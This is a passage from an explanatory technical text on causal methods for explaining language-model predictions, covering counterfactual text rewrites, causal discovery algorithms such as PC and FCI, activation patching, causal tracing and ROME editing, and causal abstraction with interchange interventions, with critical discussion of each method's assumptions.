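The second assumption is less plausible for a classifier's probabilities than for rewards. Correcting the spelling of a CV may change the probability a lot when the model is undecided but hardly at all when it is already 99% sure, and changing a concept can move a text from one situation to the other. Using log-odds, which have no ceiling, would reduce the problem.

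Toker and colleagues did not include the double rewrite among the eight methods they compared, so it is unclear how much it would improve rewriting's poor performance. The double rewrite could remove the part of the error that comes from Gemini's style, but it can't help a rewriter guess how education depends on gender.

### Do the effects carry over to natural texts?

Thirteen annotators rated a sample of the synthetic texts as fluent, with average scores above 4.7 out of 5. They found the intended concept values in 94.2% of cases overall but only 84.7% in the CVs. They also found it believable that each pair of texts described the same person in two versions of the world, with an average score of 4.44.

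But fluent texts can still be unlike anything an applicant would send. The instructions required GPT-4o to mention every concept explicitly, so one applicant states her age, race and gender in her second sentence. In the counterfactual version, she credits "my medium socioeconomic background" with her work ethic. In real CVs, readers infer race or class from names, schools and addresses. A developer may well have trained a model to ignore a plain statement of race without changing how it responds to a name. Low sensitivity on these texts would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats real applicants equally.

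The same pair differs in more than the concept. When the applicant's background changes from low to medium, the new version also mentions leading teams, which the original doesn't. The counterfactual is still exact by definition, because GPT-4o's way of writing is part of the structural causal model. But if a hiring model scores the second version higher, the reason could be the sentence about leadership.

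Toker and colleagues reply that their equations need not be realistic, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model, not to the labour market. They are right that the measured effects are real effects on the model's output for these texts. But the reversal between the restaurant reviews and the synthetic data is a reason to doubt that the best explanation method for these texts will also be the best for others. They also argue that language models now write a growing share of real text. That makes the style less of a problem, but even an applicant who uses a chatbot is unlikely to let it state her socioeconomic status.

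Reber and colleagues start from human texts, but this only partly avoids the problem, because their double rewrite compares two texts that GPT-4o has polished. If a reward model responds more strongly to helpfulness in rough prose than in polished prose, the estimate won't reflect that difference.

Researchers could use the restaurant reviews to test directly whether synthetic pairs give the same estimates as human-edited pairs. They would have a language model write new reviews from the same labels for food, service, ambiance and noise, then measure the four effects on one classifier with each set of pairs.

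## Can a model's causal diagram be learned from data about its answers?

To rewrite a CV for a different gender, someone must first decide which of the applicant's other attributes may change too. Toker and colleagues based that decision on their own equations, and with real CVs we would rely on an expert's causal diagram. Causal discovery instead tries to infer the diagram's arrows from data. To study a model's predictions, we would give a discovery algorithm a log of concept values and model outputs, and it would return the causal diagrams consistent with the log.

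In papers on language models, "causal discovery" more often means asking a model whether one thing in the world causes another. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues stress that their diagrams describe the model, not the world.

### From independence to arrows

The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It applies d-separation in reverse:

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
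2. Test whether the two variables in each pair are independent, first overall and then with one, two or more other variables held fixed. If any test finds independence, remove the line and record what was held fixed.
3. Find every trio X – Z – Y in which no line connects X and Y. If Z was not among the variables held fixed when X and Y came out independent, Z must be a collider, so draw X → Z ← Y.
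4. Give a remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a loop or a collider that step 3 did not find.

We can try this on the earlier table of 400 CVs, which records career gaps, seniority and invitations. All three pairs of variables correlate. With seniority held fixed, however, the invitation rate is the same with and without a gap, so the algorithm removes the line between gap and invitation. It adds no arrows in step 3, because seniority was held fixed in the test that separated the other two. Three diagrams remain:

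- gap → seniority → invitation
- gap ← seniority → invitation
- gap ← seniority ← invitation

These diagrams are Markov equivalent, which means that they imply the same independences. Collecting more CVs won't help us choose among them, because any table that fits one fits the other two. We can discard the third, since an invitation can't affect the seniority of the person invited. The other two are the diagrams we compared earlier, and a gap affects the invitation in only one of them. So the algorithm can't determine whether a gap affects the invitation, which is what an applicant with a career gap would want to know.

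Colliders are more informative. Suppose half of 400 applicants have a degree, half have experience, the two are independent, and the model invites everyone who has at least one. The algorithm therefore removes the line between degree and experience without holding anything fixed. Among the 300 invited applicants, however, the two are dependent, because half of those with a degree have experience and all of those without a degree do. The only diagram that fits is degree → invitation ← experience, so the log determines both arrows even if nobody tells the algorithm that invitations come last.

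Some methods can choose between equivalent diagrams by assuming a particular form for the equations, as in the additive noise models that Karimi mentions. Such an assumption seems hard to justify for the way a language model combines concepts.

### What the tests assume

The PC algorithm assumes that every independence in the data results from a missing arrow. Statisticians call this assumption the faithfulness condition, which is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful. The assumption fails when two effects cancel. In the workplace violence data, for example, a nurse's race has a direct effect on her risk of violence and an opposite effect through her department, and the two largely cancel. If they cancelled exactly, race and risk would be independent overall. Given only race, department and risk, the algorithm would remove the line between race and risk, treat the department as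 a collider, and wrongly draw an arrow from risk to department.

The condition also fails when one variable is a fixed function of another. Holding the second variable fixed makes the first constant. A constant is independent of everything, so the algorithm may remove arrows that belong in the diagram.

The tests also need a lot of data, because a weak dependence in a small sample looks like independence. Holding variables fixed divides the data into small groups. Five concepts with eight possible values each have 32,768 combinations, but the medical dataset that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used has only 1,448 texts. One wrong result can misdirect several arrows, since later steps build on earlier ones.

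Finally, the PC algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables. An auditor who picks the concepts can't be sure of this. The FCI algorithm (short for "fast causal inference") drops the assumption, but its conclusions are weaker. It returns a partial ancestral graph, in which a circle marks an end of a line that the data leave undetermined. Between a feature Z and a prediction Ŷ, the possible results are:

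| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction, directly or through other variables |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z does not cause the prediction, but the two share a hidden common cause |
| Z ◦→ Ŷ | Z causes the prediction, or they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| no line | Z and the prediction are independent once some set of the measured variables is fixed |

For the 400 CVs, FCI would return seniority ◦→ invitation. The model might respond to seniority, or to the applicant's age, which also affects seniority.

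Independences in the data can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose the data show that A affects Z, and that A and the prediction are independent once Z is fixed. If Z and the prediction had a hidden common cause, Z would be a collider between A and that cause, so fixing Z would make A and the prediction dependent. Since they are independent, there is no such cause, and FCI can draw a full arrow from Z to the prediction.

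### Finding the features behind a prediction

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) use FCI to explain models whose internals they can't see. Their models classify images, but the method needs only the predictions and a list of labelled features, so it could be applied to CVs too. They assume that the true label (such as an illness) causes the features (symptoms), which determine the pixels, which determine the prediction. A symptom that the classifier doesn't use will still correlate with its output, because the illness causes both. In advance, they rule out only arrows from the prediction to the features.

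They first tested the method on artificial images of bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier they had built to use only vertical and horizontal bars. A triangle was more likely in images with a horizontal bar or a circle, appearing in 12% of images with neither, 55% of those with only the horizontal bar, and 82% of those with both. They then left horizontal bars off the list of features, as a careless auditor might. Triangles correlated with the prediction, but FCI correctly returned triangle ↔ prediction, and it marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

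FCI could rule out triangles as a cause because the data included circles, which had no effect on the classifier. Circles and predictions were independent overall but dependent within the groups of images with and without a triangle. This makes the triangle a collider, so it can't be a cause of the prediction. Without a variable like the circles, FCI would probably have given triangles a circle mark, meaning "possible cause".

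For a more realistic test, Sani and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in 239 chest X-rays, where it was about 75% accurate. They ran FCI on 100 resampled versions of the data, with seven findings from the radiologists' reports. FCI regularly marked three findings (atelectasis, infiltration and effusion) as causes or possible causes of the network's output, but not others, such as nodules. They found this reassuring because the three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

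The choice of images makes this result less convincing. The healthy controls were X-rays whose reports listed no findings, so any image with a finding came from the pneumonia group. Every finding would then correlate with the output of any network that detects pneumonia better than chance, whichever part of the image the network responds to. The three stable findings may simply have been the ones common enough for the tests to detect this correlation.

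The results for a network that classifies birds were less consistent. In the first version of their paper, Sani and colleagues reported wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as the most stable possible causes. In a later version, they tightened the threshold for declaring two variables dependent from 0.05 to 0.00001 and reported size, eye colour and bill shape. Another passage in that version still names wing shape and wing pattern. The classifier's accuracy was 86.57% in both versions. Nobody knows which features the network uses, so we can't tell which list is better.

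Sani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest checking the arrows by editing images realistically. They expected advances in generative models to make such edits feasible for both images and texts. Such edits are now possible for texts, as the work on rewritten reviews and CVs demonstrates. An auditor who can query a language model should therefore test a suspected cause by rewriting the text. Causal discovery is more useful to an auditor who has only a log of past decisions, because FCI requires the model's predictions but not access to the model.

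The researchers also compare their method with the feature-attribution method SHAP and a similar one, LIME. Both highlighted regions such as the bird's body, which does not distinguish the shape of a wing from its pattern. The researchers then construct an example in which a feature that affects the output scores zero because a confounder was left off the list. Scoring human-level features doesn't solve this, because the analyst still has to know what else belongs on the list.

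### Can attention supply the diagram?

The methods so far need many cases and give one diagram for all of them. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) claim to recover a separate diagram for each text from one pass through a network. Each diagram's nodes are the tokens of the text.

Their argument compares two equations. The weighted sums of an attention layer can be written as Z = AV, where each row of A holds one token's attention weights and each row of V holds the numbers that one token contributes, called its values. In an SCM with linear equations, X = GX + ΛU, where G contains the strengths of the arrows and Λ scales the background terms U. Solving for X gives

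X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU

The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the effects along every path in the diagram. Rohekar and colleagues interpret the attention matrix A as the counterpart of (I − G)⁻¹Λ, and the values V as the counterpart of U. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and equally variable, the covariance matrix of the layer's output is AAᵀ. The researchers calculate correlations from this covariance matrix and pass them to a causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden causes.

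The correlation between two tokens in AAᵀ is the cosine similarity of their rows of attention weights, so two tokens are correlated when they attend to the same tokens. For example, if one token's weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their correlation is 0.98.

This equals the correlation of the layer's outputs only if the tokens' values are uncorrelated. Rohekar and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem, but that theorem is about the shape of a sum's distribution and gives no reason to think that the values of "bad" and "film" are uncorrelated. They use the last attention layer, where each token's activations already contain information from the other tokens, so the values are probably correlated.

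The comparison between the equations is also weaker than it looks, because for any full-rank covariance matrix and any order of the tokens, some linear SCM reproduces the matrix exactly. Finding one that matches the attention matrix is therefore no evidence that the text came from such an SCM. The paper's main theorem instead assumes that every training text was generated by an SCM over its own symbols, and that each token can be recovered from its activations in the last layer. Under those assumptions, a sound discovery algorithm returns a class of diagrams that includes the true one. But it is unclear what the true diagram of a film review would be, or in what sense the word "but" could cause the word "bad".

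The practical results are better than the theory. Rohekar and colleagues used the diagrams to search for an explaining set, a small group of tokens whose removal changes the prediction. They compared their search with two others that use attention weights directly, testing all three on film reviews of different lengths, 25,000 of each. For reviews of 20 tokens, their sets contained 2.8 tokens on average, compared with 3.6 and 5.5 for the other methods. For reviews of 60 tokens, the averages were 3.5, 6.4 and 13.1. In one example, their method selected "bad" and "but", while the others selected "bad" with "pizza" or "cinema". The results were less clear for a film recommender, where their sets were smaller than those of the simpler attention method in about a quarter of sessions, larger in about a tenth, and the same size in the rest.

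If masking two words changes the model's verdict, those words affected it, regardless of how the researchers found them. The small sets of words therefore support using the diagram to choose which words to mask, but they don't show whether its arrows are correct. A search that didn't use a causal diagram might find equally small sets.

Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that errors can come from both the network and the discovery algorithm, and they expect accuracy to improve as transformers improve. But better predictions would not make the tokens' values uncorrelated, so they would not settle the dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions.

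### Letting the model propose and label the concepts

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues (June 2026) use the language model itself to produce the data. They studied Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b, and had each model do the following:

1. Classify every text. These predictions replace the dataset's own labels.
2. Read small batches of texts and propose concepts that distinguish the predicted classes. The researchers keep up to five concepts that the model often labels as supporting some classes but not others.
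3. Write chains of counterfactuals. In each of 11 rounds, the program takes every concept in turn and picks a class at random. If the concept supports that class, the model rewrites the text so that it no longer does, and otherwise so that it does. The model then labels the new text. The program keeps it if the chosen concept changed as requested and no more than one or two others changed. If not, it asks for up to five more attempts.

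The researchers then run σ-CG, a discovery algorithm that allows loops, because they see no reason to assume that a model's concepts influence each other in only one direction. They require the text to come first in the causal order and the prediction last.

The chains are meant to address the shortage of data. Some combinations of symptoms never occur in ordinary complaints, so no test can hold them fixed. Random edits fill some of these gaps and also weaken the correlations that come from real illnesses.

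The researchers used three tasks, with data consisting of 1,448 patient descriptions from the dataset of Toker and colleagues, 2,096 film reviews, and 395 Reddit items in which the model chose the better of two answers to a question. On the Reddit task, swapping the order of the answers changed the model's choice in more than 30% of cases, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They also made a separate diagram for each question, because the reasons for preferring one answer about food mostly don't apply to answers about programming.

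Since nobody knows the true diagrams, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test the learned ones by prediction. For each node, they train a logistic regression to predict its value from its parents in the diagram. They then do the same with every set of concepts that does not include all the parents. Each cell below gives, to the nearest percent, the accuracy with the parents, the average accuracy with the other sets, and how often the parents ranked in the top three.

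| Model and node predicted | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash, output | 0.67, 0.61, 100% | 0.80, 0.77, 80% | 0.79, 0.74, 58% |
| Gemini-2-Flash, concepts | 0.54, 0.51, 97% | 0.61, 0.58, 95% | 0.83, 0.72, 81% |
| gpt-OSS-20b, output | 0.67, 0.59, 100% | 0.84, 0.78, 100% | 0.83, 0.78, 53% |
| gpt-OSS-20b, concepts | 0.53, 0.48, 77% | 0.60, 0.55, 78% | 0.77, 0.67, 86% |
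| Qwen3-14B, output | 0.63, 0.56, 50% | 0.80, 0.75, 80% | 0.64, 0.62, 64% |
| Qwen3-14B, concepts | 0.65, 0.54, 93% | 0.61, 0.60, 98% | 0.88, 0.80, 83% |

The parents beat the average in every cell. A random ranking would put them in the top three about 12% of the time for outputs and 27% for concepts.

### Do accurate predictions support the arrows?

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues reason that direct causes should screen off indirect ones, so a node's parents should predict it better than other concepts do. This is reasonable for the output, which has no effects in the diagram, but wrong for the concepts, because a variable's effects also help to predict it. If fever leads a model to infer fatigue, fatigue may be the best predictor of fever even though it is not a parent of fever. A correct diagram could therefore fail this test.

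An incorrect diagram could also pass the test, because the test measures association. A symptom that the model ignores can score well if it usually occurs with one that the model uses. Probing has the same weakness, since a probe can accurately read information that the network doesn't use.

Comparing the parents with the average of the other sets also favours the parents. Suppose three of five concepts are parents of the output. Of the 27 non-empty sets that don't include all three parents, 15 have fewer than three concepts and only three have more. Adding concepts usually improves a prediction, so almost any set of three would beat this average. If all five concepts were parents, every other set would be a smaller subset of them. A fairer test would compare the parents with other sets of the same size.

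The top-three rankings are stronger evidence, but they are uneven. For Qwen's diagnoses, the parents ranked outside the top three in half of the runs. According to the paper's appendix, other sets sometimes tie with the parents but "never outperform" them. That is hard to reconcile with the Qwen result unless many ties counted against the parents.

The accuracies also cast doubt on the paper's untested assumption that the text affects the output only through the listed concepts. The researchers ran the classifications at temperature zero, so the software always picked the most likely token. If the assumption held, two texts with the same concept values should get the same diagnosis, and a sufficiently flexible predictor would be right nearly every time. Logistic regression from the parents predicted only 67% of Gemini's diagnoses. Some of the errors may occur because the regression adds up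 the contributions of separate concepts and misses the effects of combinations. The prompt also presented several patients at once, so the other patients may have influenced a diagnosis. The remaining errors would have to come from features of the text that the diagram omits. Researchers could check the assumption by looking for texts with identical concept values and different diagnoses.

The shortfall is surprising because the labels make the regression's task easier. Labelling light sensitivity as evidence for migraine comes close to stating the diagnosis. The model may also settle on migraine first and then label the symptoms to match. The learned diagram couldn't show this, because the researchers forbid arrows out of the prediction.

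Arrows between concepts are harder still to justify. In the researchers' diagram, the text comes before every concept, so it could be a common cause of any two of them. We can't hold the text fixed and watch the concepts vary, because each text gives only one set of labels. When fever and fatigue occur together, the model may be inferring one from the other, or the texts may tend to mention both. The rewriting makes this worse in one respect, because the program discards a new text when too many other concepts change, and we would expect such texts if changing one concept strongly affected the model's perception of the rest.

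Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues offer further evidence that the expansion works. As the chains grew, the diagrams for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while those for gpt-OSS kept differing by a few arrows. Adding the counterfactuals also improved predictions overall on separate test data, though not for some of Gemini's concepts in the medical task. But a biased procedure can also give a stable diagram, and the researchers expanded the test data by the same method, which favours a predictor trained on similar texts.

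The paper acknowledges three limitations. The concepts may depend on which texts happened to share a batch, because the extraction was run only once. The tests cover each node's immediate parents but not longer chains of influence. The method also relies on the model's own labels and rewrites, and the paper recommends having humans audit them or other models check them.

The researchers could run a better test with the data they have already collected. Each accepted rewrite changes a chosen concept and at most one or two others, so they could compare how often the prediction changes when the diagram has an arrow from that concept with how often it changes when there is no arrow. They could also copy the design that Sani and colleagues used with shapes, and build a text classifier that responds only to fever and congestion. They would then know that any arrow from light sensitivity to the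 classifier's output was wrong.

Researchers with access to the weights might try to run causal discovery on activations instead, which would avoid the model's own labels. Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, as exact causal discovery on the computation graph. Researchers still lack a set of variables at that level that people can understand. Independence tests are poorly suited to finding how such variables are connected, because each layer is a fixed function of the one before. If we hold all of layer 5 fixed, layer 6 can't vary, so its activations will test as independent of everything, including the output they help to produce. An engineer can avoid this problem by changing an activation and running the rest of the network.

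## How do interventions inside the network test a causal diagram?

An engineer can overwrite an activation with any number, but choosing a good one is hard. Zeros or random numbers may put the network in a state that no text would produce, which would tell us little about how it processes text. Researchers therefore often copy activations from another run of the same network, which is called activation patching. We can use a causal diagram to predict which of these copies will change the output and how, so patching can show that the diagram is wrong if those predictions fail.

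### Direct and indirect effects

The idea comes from medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease indirectly through the aspirin, which is a mediator, and directly through everything else. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the components of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as mediators to find which ones lead it to associate occupations with a gender.

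Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". Vig and colleagues measured the output by the ratio of the two, y = P(he) / P(she), which is 0.14 here. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y rose to 13.1. For a mediator M, such as one attention head, they defined three effects:

- total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
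- direct effect = y(man, with M as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1
- indirect effect = y(nurse, with M as it was for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect in this example is about 93. To measure the indirect effect, an engineer runs the network on "nurse" but replaces M with its value from the run on "man". A doctor can't do the equivalent, because it would require a patient who doesn't take the drug but takes exactly as much aspirin as the drug would have led him to take.

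These effects reflect the meaning of "man" as well as bias. A network with no bias about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", so y(nurse) would be 1. If y(man) were still 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1, because the network would still associate "man" with "he". A component with a large indirect effect may therefore process the meaning of "man" and have nothing to do with stereotypes. This could help explain why the neurons with the largest effects were mostly in the word embeddings (the numbers that first represent each word) and the first layer.

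Vig and colleagues also studied attention, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and used the attention weights as mediators. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, offsetting others that increased it.

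This experiment avoids an objection to Jain and Wallace's earlier work on attention, which imposed attention weights that perhaps no network would compute. Vig and colleagues instead copied weights that the same network had computed for a nearly identical sentence.

### Activation patching step by step

Patching needs two runs. The base run is the one we intervene on, and the source run supplies the new activations.

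1. Run the network on the source text and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base text until it reaches the chosen component.
3. Overwrite that component's activations, usually at one position in the text, with the saved ones.
4. Let the later layers run as normal and compare the output with that of the unpatched base run.
5. Repeat for other components and positions.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In a clean run, they saved all the activations. In a corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. They then repeated the corrupted run but restored one activation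 to its clean value. The indirect effect of that activation is

P(Seattle, corrupted run with the activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations of layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring activations in the last layers, at the position where the model makes its prediction, also had a large effect. Meng and colleagues expected this, because the network computes its output from those activations.

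Within each layer, they also measured attention separately from the feed-forward module, which processes each position by itself. At the last token of the subject, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

We can't add these effects up as shares of the total. Layer 16's activations depend heavily on layer 15's at the same position, so restoring either layer may bring back the same information. Researchers also often restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so they locate the effect less precisely.

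Meng and colleagues then tested individual paths in the diagram. They restored an activation in a low layer but kept the feed-forward modules at that position frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the effect had passed through those modules. Freezing the attention modules instead did not have a similar result. This experiment is stronger evidence for the path early activation → feed-forward modules → output than restoring an activation alone, because it tests the middle of the path as well as its start.

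### Three choices that affect the result

A patching experiment compares two runs, so its result depends on how they differ. If we patch from "The Eiffel Tower is in downtown", we find components that respond differently to the two landmarks. We would miss a component that is necessary but does the same thing for both, such as detecting that the next word should be a city. Adding noise instead doesn't require a second landmark, but it gives the network numbers that no word would produce. Meng and colleagues report that their findings were much the same under different kinds of noise.

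The direction of the patch also matters. We can restore a component in a corrupted run, as they did, or corrupt it in a clean run. Suppose components A and B both support the correct answer, and the noise disables both.

| The network needs | Restoring A in the corrupted run | Corrupting A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | the answer stays wrong | the answer becomes wrong |
| either A or B | the answer becomes right | the answer stays right |

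A researcher who only restores components would conclude that A is irrelevant in the first row, and one who only corrupts them would conclude the same in the second. Running both experiments distinguishes the two diagrams. The example also shows why direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect. When the network needs both A and B, changing the input while holding A fixed has no effect, and neither does changing A alone, but changing the input and letting A change with it changes the answer. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects summed to roughly the total in GPT-2, which surprised them because the network is not linear.

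The last choice is how to measure the output. Suppose one patch raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.1% to 1%, and another, in a different sentence, raises it from 50% to 60%. The second effect is about eleven times larger in percentage points, but the first patch multiplies the odds by ten and the second by only 1.5. If a researcher averages over many sentences, this choice can change which component appears to have the largest effect. Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other measures and found that their conclusions held.

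Patching every component separately requires one run for each. A common shortcut uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) × gradient of the output

This method is a linear approximation of how the output changes between the two activations, so researchers usually check the most important components with real patches.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

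If the middle feed-forward modules recall facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, ROME, to test this. They treat the last matrix of a feed-forward module, W, as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, from which later layers produce the answer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and replace W with

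Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the key for "Space Needle" and C records which keys are common in ordinary text. Λ is proportional to the difference between v* and the value W currently gives for k*. The new matrix turns k* into v* and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

On a test with 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact achieved 99.6%, so success on the edited statement is weak evidence that ROME found the fact's location.

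Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection directly. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect at several layers and then edited the fact at those same layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

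rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If tracing locates the fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9, and edits there worked well even for the many facts that tracing placed in other layers.

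This test was less informative than the percentages make it look. Average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from the last layer's poor results. Still, the high scores are a reason to doubt that an edit has to be made where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues report the same lack of connection for other models, editing methods and measures of success.

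Meng and colleagues saw a connection between tracing effects and editing success because they compared averages. Across many facts, middle layers have large tracing effects and are also good places to edit. Hase and colleagues compared the two measurements fact by fact and found no connection.

The results are compatible because tracing and editing are different interventions. Causal tracing changes activations but not weights, so it measures which activations carry the information during a run. An edit changes weights and can introduce a new answer that later layers pass on, even if the old answer came from elsewhere in the network. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks to bring editing closer to tracing. The tracing effect was most useful for predicting whether an edit would succeed in a task they call Fact Forcing, where the edit makes the model give the correct answer despite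 a noisy subject, as restoring an activation does. Even in that task, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing effect did.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) raises doubts about both halves of Meng and colleagues' original work. Many individual facts did not show the pattern they had found on average. Edits also failed to carry over to related statements. If an edited model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME scored much lower on reversed and synonymous statements than on the edited ones.

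Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and chose to edit layers 3 to 10. It also edited the same 1,000 facts in eight candidate ranges of layers and compared the results. Given the findings of Hase and colleagues, this comparison is a better reason than tracing for choosing a range.

### Causal abstraction

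Mediation analysis tests a diagram with one variable between input and output. An explanation of how a network reaches an answer usually needs several such variables, each representing a large group of activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions under which a simple causal model H correctly summarises a network L.

We first need an alignment between them. It assigns each variable in H its own group of activations in L and gives a rule for translating the values of those activations into a value of the variable. Activations that correspond to nothing in H are left out. H is a causal abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in H,

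translate(L after i) = H after the counterpart of i

We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the simple model.

This condition rules out variables that lump together things with different effects. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) gives a standard example from medicine. Experiments seemed to show that higher total cholesterol could both raise and lower the risk of heart disease. The total combines two types of cholesterol with different effects, so setting the total doesn't determine the risk. The earlier example of a CV's "tone" has the same problem.

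### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers perfectly. Our hypothesis is that it adds a + b, stores the sum, and then adds c. As a causal model, this is

S = a + b, output = S + c

The Stanford AI Lab uses this kind of network to introduce the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have for another input. In our example, the base input is (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. If we set S to 9 in the base run, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

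We then do the same in the network. We pick the activations we believe hold S, save them from the run on (4, 5, 6), and copy them into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the network outputs 12, the prediction was correct. If it still outputs 6, those activations had no effect on the answer in this test.

However, we would also see 12 if the activations held b + c, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. We can distinguish the hypotheses with a second source, such as (4, 6, 9).

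| What the copied activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the output that the causal model predicts. If every source matches its base, the patches change nothing and the measure becomes ordinary accuracy. A network can be right about every input and still have a low interchange intervention accuracy if it solves the task differently from the causal model.

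When there are few possible inputs, we can check them all. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. Using code, they confirmed that the network and the simple algorithm always agreed, even when they patched two variables from two different sources. Nobody can test every pair of English sentences, so even a perfect score for a language model leaves some cases untested.

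A perfect score also doesn't show that the network has added a and b by the point we patched. Suppose the copied activations hold a and b as separate numbers, and a later layer adds all three inputs. Copying both from (4, 5, 6) still gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The definition of causal abstraction permits this, because an alignment may treat every pair with the same sum as the same value. To find out whether the addition has happened, we can try copying a alone. If that gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the network still has a separate record of a.

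### Learning where a variable is stored

Any set of activations could hold S, so the number of possible alignments is enormous, but researchers can use probes to narrow the search. A network may also spread a variable over hundreds of activations that each help represent other things. Copying whole activations would then change more than the intended variable.

Distributed alignment search deals with this by looking for directions instead of individual activations. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe how it works. Let h be the list of activations in a layer and R a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The method patches only the part of h that lies along those directions:

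h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

To learn R, a training program makes many such patches and adjusts R to bring the network's outputs closer to those the causal model predicts. The network's weights do not change. The researchers then calculate the interchange accuracy using the learned directions.

Pîslar and colleagues applied this to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They searched for 256 directions in each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could patch each of the three numbers separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could patch only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the network starts by adding the first two numbers was more accurate than the hypotheses that it starts with either of the other two pairs. They suggest this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number it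 can use the first but not the third.

The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete total was perfectly accurate in every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. As with the separate numbers, if the 256 directions carry all the information about the three inputs, patching them replaces the whole answer, whether or not the layer has computed a sum. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial because it doesn't specify any steps between the inputs and the total.

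Learning the alignment makes the test less strict, because the program searches for directions that make the hypothesis succeed. A sufficiently flexible search could make very different diagrams fit, so it helps to restrict the search to a limited number of straight directions. Researchers should also measure accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

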